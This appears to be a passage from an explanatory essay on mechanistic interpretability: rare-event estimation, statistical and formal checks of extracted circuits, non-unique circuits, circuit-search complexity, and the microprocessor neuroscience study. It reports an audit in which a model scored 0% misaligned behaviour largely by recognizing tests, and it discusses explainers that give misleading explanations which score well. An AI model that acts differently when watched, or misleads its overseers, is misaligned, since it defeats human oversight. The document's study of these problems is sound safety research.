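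The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, which is why ARC cares about it. With roughly the computation needed for 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. The 5,700 samples would usually include no such event. If the event were an AI system undermining its operators, a developer would want to know how likely it was before it happened.

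Training, however, gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge. They expect to need a record of how training selected the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) announces at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods and encourages contestants to use language models. But this contest, too, is about random networks, so a winning entry would not explain the 432-parameter one.

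Christiano hopes that gradient descent, the process that trains networks, can eventually find explanations of them too. He puts the chance that this is tractable below 50%, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Even if ARC succeeds, people might not be able to read the explanations. He expects that an explanation of a chess program would let people estimate its win rate with less computation than playing the games, but that they wouldn't learn the rules of chess from it. ARC's approach could therefore succeed without producing the readable code that Tegmark wants.

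### Whether full understanding is the right goal

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that more interpretability researchers should work directly on practical safety problems, and that they can help without fully understanding a model. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers were able to make it less aware of being tested without knowing the algorithm it used to recognize tests. They derived a direction in its activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

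The DeepMind team also cites its own experience. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't say how a smaller error was useful. It learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had planted in a model. The team considers work on full explanations one of several approaches that might succeed, and thinks practical results should decide its value, but doesn't say the work should stop.

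The Sonnet example also shows the limits of partial understanding. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests, so 8% is not necessarily the rate at which it would misbehave if it suspected nothing. Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse transformers, makes this point more generally in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares a fix that nobody understands to changing software settings until a program happens to work. Such a fix may fail without warning on a different model, and future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. He also argues that the field can measure its progress, because every current method scores zero on the strictest tests available, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

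The first reply to Gao's essay objects that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering one question at a time would not avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. ARC's standard avoids part of this objection, since a computer can hold the explanation and a person needs only the estimate. But the person must then know which question to ask, because an estimate of how often a network picks the wrong number does not measure a failure that nobody thought to define.

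## When an extracted explanation can be wrong although it passes its tests

A wrong explanation can pass its tests because the tests used too few inputs, because several different explanations would have passed, or because the method finds patterns that explain little. Stricter tests exist, but some take too long to run on a large network. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

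### What 65,536 matching outputs show

MIPS accepted a recurrent network once it got all 65,536 samples in a test batch right. Suppose somebody runs an extracted program and its target network on that many random inputs and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3/n
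```

For 65,536 inputs, the bound on the disagreement rate is 3/65,536, or about 1 in 22,000. A program run a million times a day could disagree with the network about 46 times a day and still have passed the test.

The 3/n bound holds only if the test inputs were not used to choose the program. If an explainer writes 1,000 candidates and reports one that passes, the bound rises to about 10/n, because each candidate is another chance for a bad program to pass. Testing the chosen program on fresh inputs restores the 3/n bound.

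The bound also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. A network that reads 64 bits could behave normally except on one particular string. The chance that 65,536 random draws include that string is about 1 in 280 trillion. The bound would still be correct, because mismatches are extremely rare among random inputs, but anyone who knows the string could cause a mismatch every time by entering it.

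Tests of a network's internals need many trials too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studies claims that a set of components carries some variable. To test such a claim, researchers patch the components and count how often the output changes as predicted. If the claim requires a success rate above 90% and the true rate is 91%, they need a few thousand trials to distinguish the two. If the true rate is 90.1%, they need about 100 times as many, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Audits of 66 claims about language models followed this inverse-square relationship.

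### Checking every input in a region

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably agree with the network, within a chosen tolerance, on every input close to a given set of examples. They join a copy of the circuit to the whole network so both receive the same input. A program called a verifier determines whether any of these inputs could make the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance, usually by calculating limits on the possible outputs across all of them. These limits can be too wide, so the verifier may fail to confirm a good circuit, but it should not confirm a bad one.

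One possible circuit for the absolute-value network keeps the path through neuron 1 and sets neuron 2 to zero. For the input 0.2, the circuit and the network both output 0.2, so the circuit passes a test on this input. But the region within 0.5 of this input includes −0.3, where the network outputs 0.3 and the circuit outputs 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier would reject the circuit.

Replacement values can change a circuit's score considerably, and Hadad and colleagues offer a second guarantee that covers them. It requires the circuit to match the network for every replacement value that inputs from a chosen region could produce. Suppose the input is 5 and the replacements for neuron 2 come from inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The output then stays between 5 and 5.1, so the circuit passes. It fails if the replacements come from inputs between −10 and 10, because the output can then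 reach 15.

In experiments on image models, Hadad and colleagues found that even infinitesimal changes to the input could break circuits that had passed tests on sampled inputs. They gave proofs for their own circuits, but the circuits came from standard models used in verification research, not language models. A proof also doesn't cover a trigger outside the region of inputs it applies to. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to address such rare failures, but so far they work only on random or tiny networks.

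### Sixteen circuits with the same output

Several explanations can match a network perfectly on every input. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed this with MLPs trained on Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the researchers used two methods: finding circuits and then interpreting them, and proposing algorithms and then looking for them in the network. A single network could contain several circuits that made no errors, each circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

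An invented network from Hadad and colleagues' paper shows how this can happen. It has two input bits, a and b, and six components:

| Component | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | b | a | a | a ^ b | a ^ b | 0 |

The symbol ^ again means exclusive or. The network combines all six values with exclusive or, and since two equal values cancel, the output is always b. Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 output b for all four possible inputs. Five of these 16 are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller subset that also works. One is v1 alone, and the other four each pair v2 or v3 with v4 or v5.

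These five circuits represent two algorithms. The circuit with only v1 copies b. A circuit such as the one with v2 and v4 checks whether the bits differ and flips a if they do, which also gives b.

"Copy b" is simpler, but it poorly describes what happens inside the full network. It implies that v4 is irrelevant, yet removing v4 changes the network's output from b to a. Removing any one of the first five components breaks the network, even though v1 alone would be sufficient. A complete description would include all five and identify which ones cancel. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from asking for a small circuit.

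A preference for simplicity can't always single out one explanation either. The circuit made of v2 and v4 is as simple as the one made of v3 and v4, and v2 and v3 do exactly the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations.

Some evidence indicates that the problem also affects language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that it persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

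Different networks can also do the same task with different circuits, so an explanation of one network may not fit another that behaves identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* examined 30 recurrent networks that computed the parity of a string of bits with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that passed the 90% patching test had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

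### When the choice of explanation matters

An explanation can be useful without being the only correct one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) takes the practical view that a good circuit gives a short description and lets people predict or control behaviour. "Copy b" is enough to predict the output of the six-component network, but someone who plans to remove a component needs the longer account.

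A more abstract description also leaves out some differences between circuits. After pruning, Huang and colleagues' ten networks for finding the most frequent letter had seven different circuits, but the program extracted from each network was the same.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the problems that arise when someone submits an explanation as evidence although other explanations are possible, and reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also mentions two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct but impossible to compare. An auditor who receives a single circuit would need to know whether other reasonable choices of method would have produced a different one.

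### Comparing two networks without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm. Their test doesn't require them to choose a description of the algorithm.

In each round, their method makes two variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. It then compares the variants' activations, allowing for linear transformations such as rescaling. Is a variant more similar to its sibling or to a variant of the other network? If both networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should win only about half the time. Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side, so if the sibling wins s times in n rounds, the score is

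```
congruity = 1 - |s/n - 1|
```

In ten rounds, 20 wins for the sibling give a score of 0, which suggests different algorithms. Thirteen wins give a score of 0.7, and ten give 1.

To test whether the score was reliable, Sun and Toneva used RASP to build six transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, each using a different method, and two count to find duplicates. They then trained 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high between variants with the same planted algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

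Sun and Toneva next tried the method on the Mary and John task, for which earlier research had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they could not explain why.

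The method helps determine whether an explanation carries over from one network to another. It doesn't remove the original ambiguity, because someone must find a circuit before they can know which components the variants may change.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Examining every possible circuit to settle such questions is impractical, because a network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether a cleverer search could avoid checking so many in MLPs, treating each neuron as a component.

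Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it. Finding one is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. A method that was always fast for one of these problems could be used to solve all the others quickly too.

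| Question about an MLP | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that matches the network on one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that matches on all inputs? | Believed to be harder still |
| Which circuit matches on one input and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | Fast |

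The first row helps explain why researchers can label neurons throughout a language model but usually limit searches for complete circuits to one behaviour. The third question is harder than the second because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every input. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that the difficulty remains when the network is shallow or when a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable.

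The last row concerns what is called a quasi-minimal circuit. A program can find one by removing components in a fixed order and searching for a point where the circuit breaks. In the six-component network, removing v6, v5 and v4 leaves a circuit that still outputs b. Removing v3 as well leaves v1 and v2, which output a ^ b. So v1, v2 and v3 form a quasi-minimal circuit, with v3 as its breaking point. A program can find such a point among a million components in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

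The result is easy to misread because the circuit breaks without v3, even though v1 alone would have been enough. Removing components one at a time, as ACDC does, has a similar weakness. In this network, ACDC would remove v6 and then stop with five components, because any further single removal changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC sometimes works well because it is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

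These theorems concern the hardest networks that anyone could construct, and training may produce easier ones. Deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula is also NP-complete in general, yet programs for this problem often work well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the circuit problem for one input can be efficiently translated into the formula problem, so those programs might help with circuits too. Researchers can also accept a circuit that is not the smallest, or train networks to be easy to explain, as MIPS does.

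Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks have such a convenient structure, and write that the evidence available in 2025 is against it. Huang and colleagues later extracted short programs from small transformers, which is some evidence for such structure, but only in networks trained on one narrow task each. How hard the search is in practice for large language models remains an empirical question.

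### A microprocessor with known workings

An explanation can also fail because the method was unsuited to the system. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

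They first removed the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games and not others. A few affected only Donkey Kong, because that game happened to need the simple jobs they do, such as helping to add binary digits. Concluding that these transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong would fit the measurements but be wrong.

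Recording the activity of single transistors was also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting brightness. Another method estimates influence by checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. For the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

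A third analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of the methods recovered what engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. The researchers already had the complete wiring diagram and could record everything, so more data would not have helped.

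### What follows for an AI neuroscientist

Tegmark's AI neuroscientist could also infer the wrong function from a real effect if it relied on similar methods. Removing single attention heads resembles removing single transistors, and labelling a neuron by the text that activates it resembles linking a transistor to pixel brightness.

Researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, as Chris Olah points out in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). People often argue that this makes artificial networks much easier to study than brains. But access alone is not enough to explain how a system works, since Jonas and Kording had nearly this much access to their chip.

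They made limited use of it, however. They watched only three games start, and each game uses many parts of the chip at once. They suggest that running simpler code could separate the computations, and that someone who understood binary encoding might be able to find an adder. Interpretability researchers can already write inputs that isolate one computation, patch in activations from a second input and test a specific hypothesis, and MIPS recovered an adder from a trained network. The study is therefore a stronger warning about searching for patterns without a hypothesis than about reverse-engineering in general.

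Jonas and Kording also recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are known before relying on them elsewhere. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks to test neuroscience's methods. Tracr and InterpBench provide networks with known algorithms built into them, which can be used to test interpretability methods.

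### Checking an explainer that nobody has to trust

When the explainer is a language model, it may recall a published answer or make one up. An untrustworthy explainer could also give misleading explanations that score well. The checks therefore need to work whether or not the explainer is trustworthy, and people must be able to run them without its help.

One such check is causal replacement, in which researchers replace part of the network with its explanation and see whether the network still behaves the same. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for brains, under which someone understands a region when they could replace it with a synthetic part. The persuasiveness of a report doesn't affect the result, at least when the explanation is a program. If the explanation is in words, people also have to trust the simulator that turns it into outputs. The replacement should also preserve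 the network's behavior better than removing the part does, a comparison that weakened some of the results for attention heads. Even then, the result covers only the inputs the researchers tried.

Researchers can measure how often an explainer is wrong by testing it on networks with known, planted algorithms, provided the explainer has no access to the answers. The resulting error rate doesn't show whether a particular explanation of another network is correct. It is most informative when the test networks resemble the one that needs explaining, but the available test networks are far smaller than current language models.

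A checked proof removes the need to trust the explainer, as in Tegmark's plan, but people still have to make sure the proof covers what they need. Hadad and colleagues' proofs, for example, show only that a circuit's outputs match the network's. For the six-component network, a verifier could certify both "copy b" and "flip a if the bits differ", but neither certificate would show that removing v4 changes the output.
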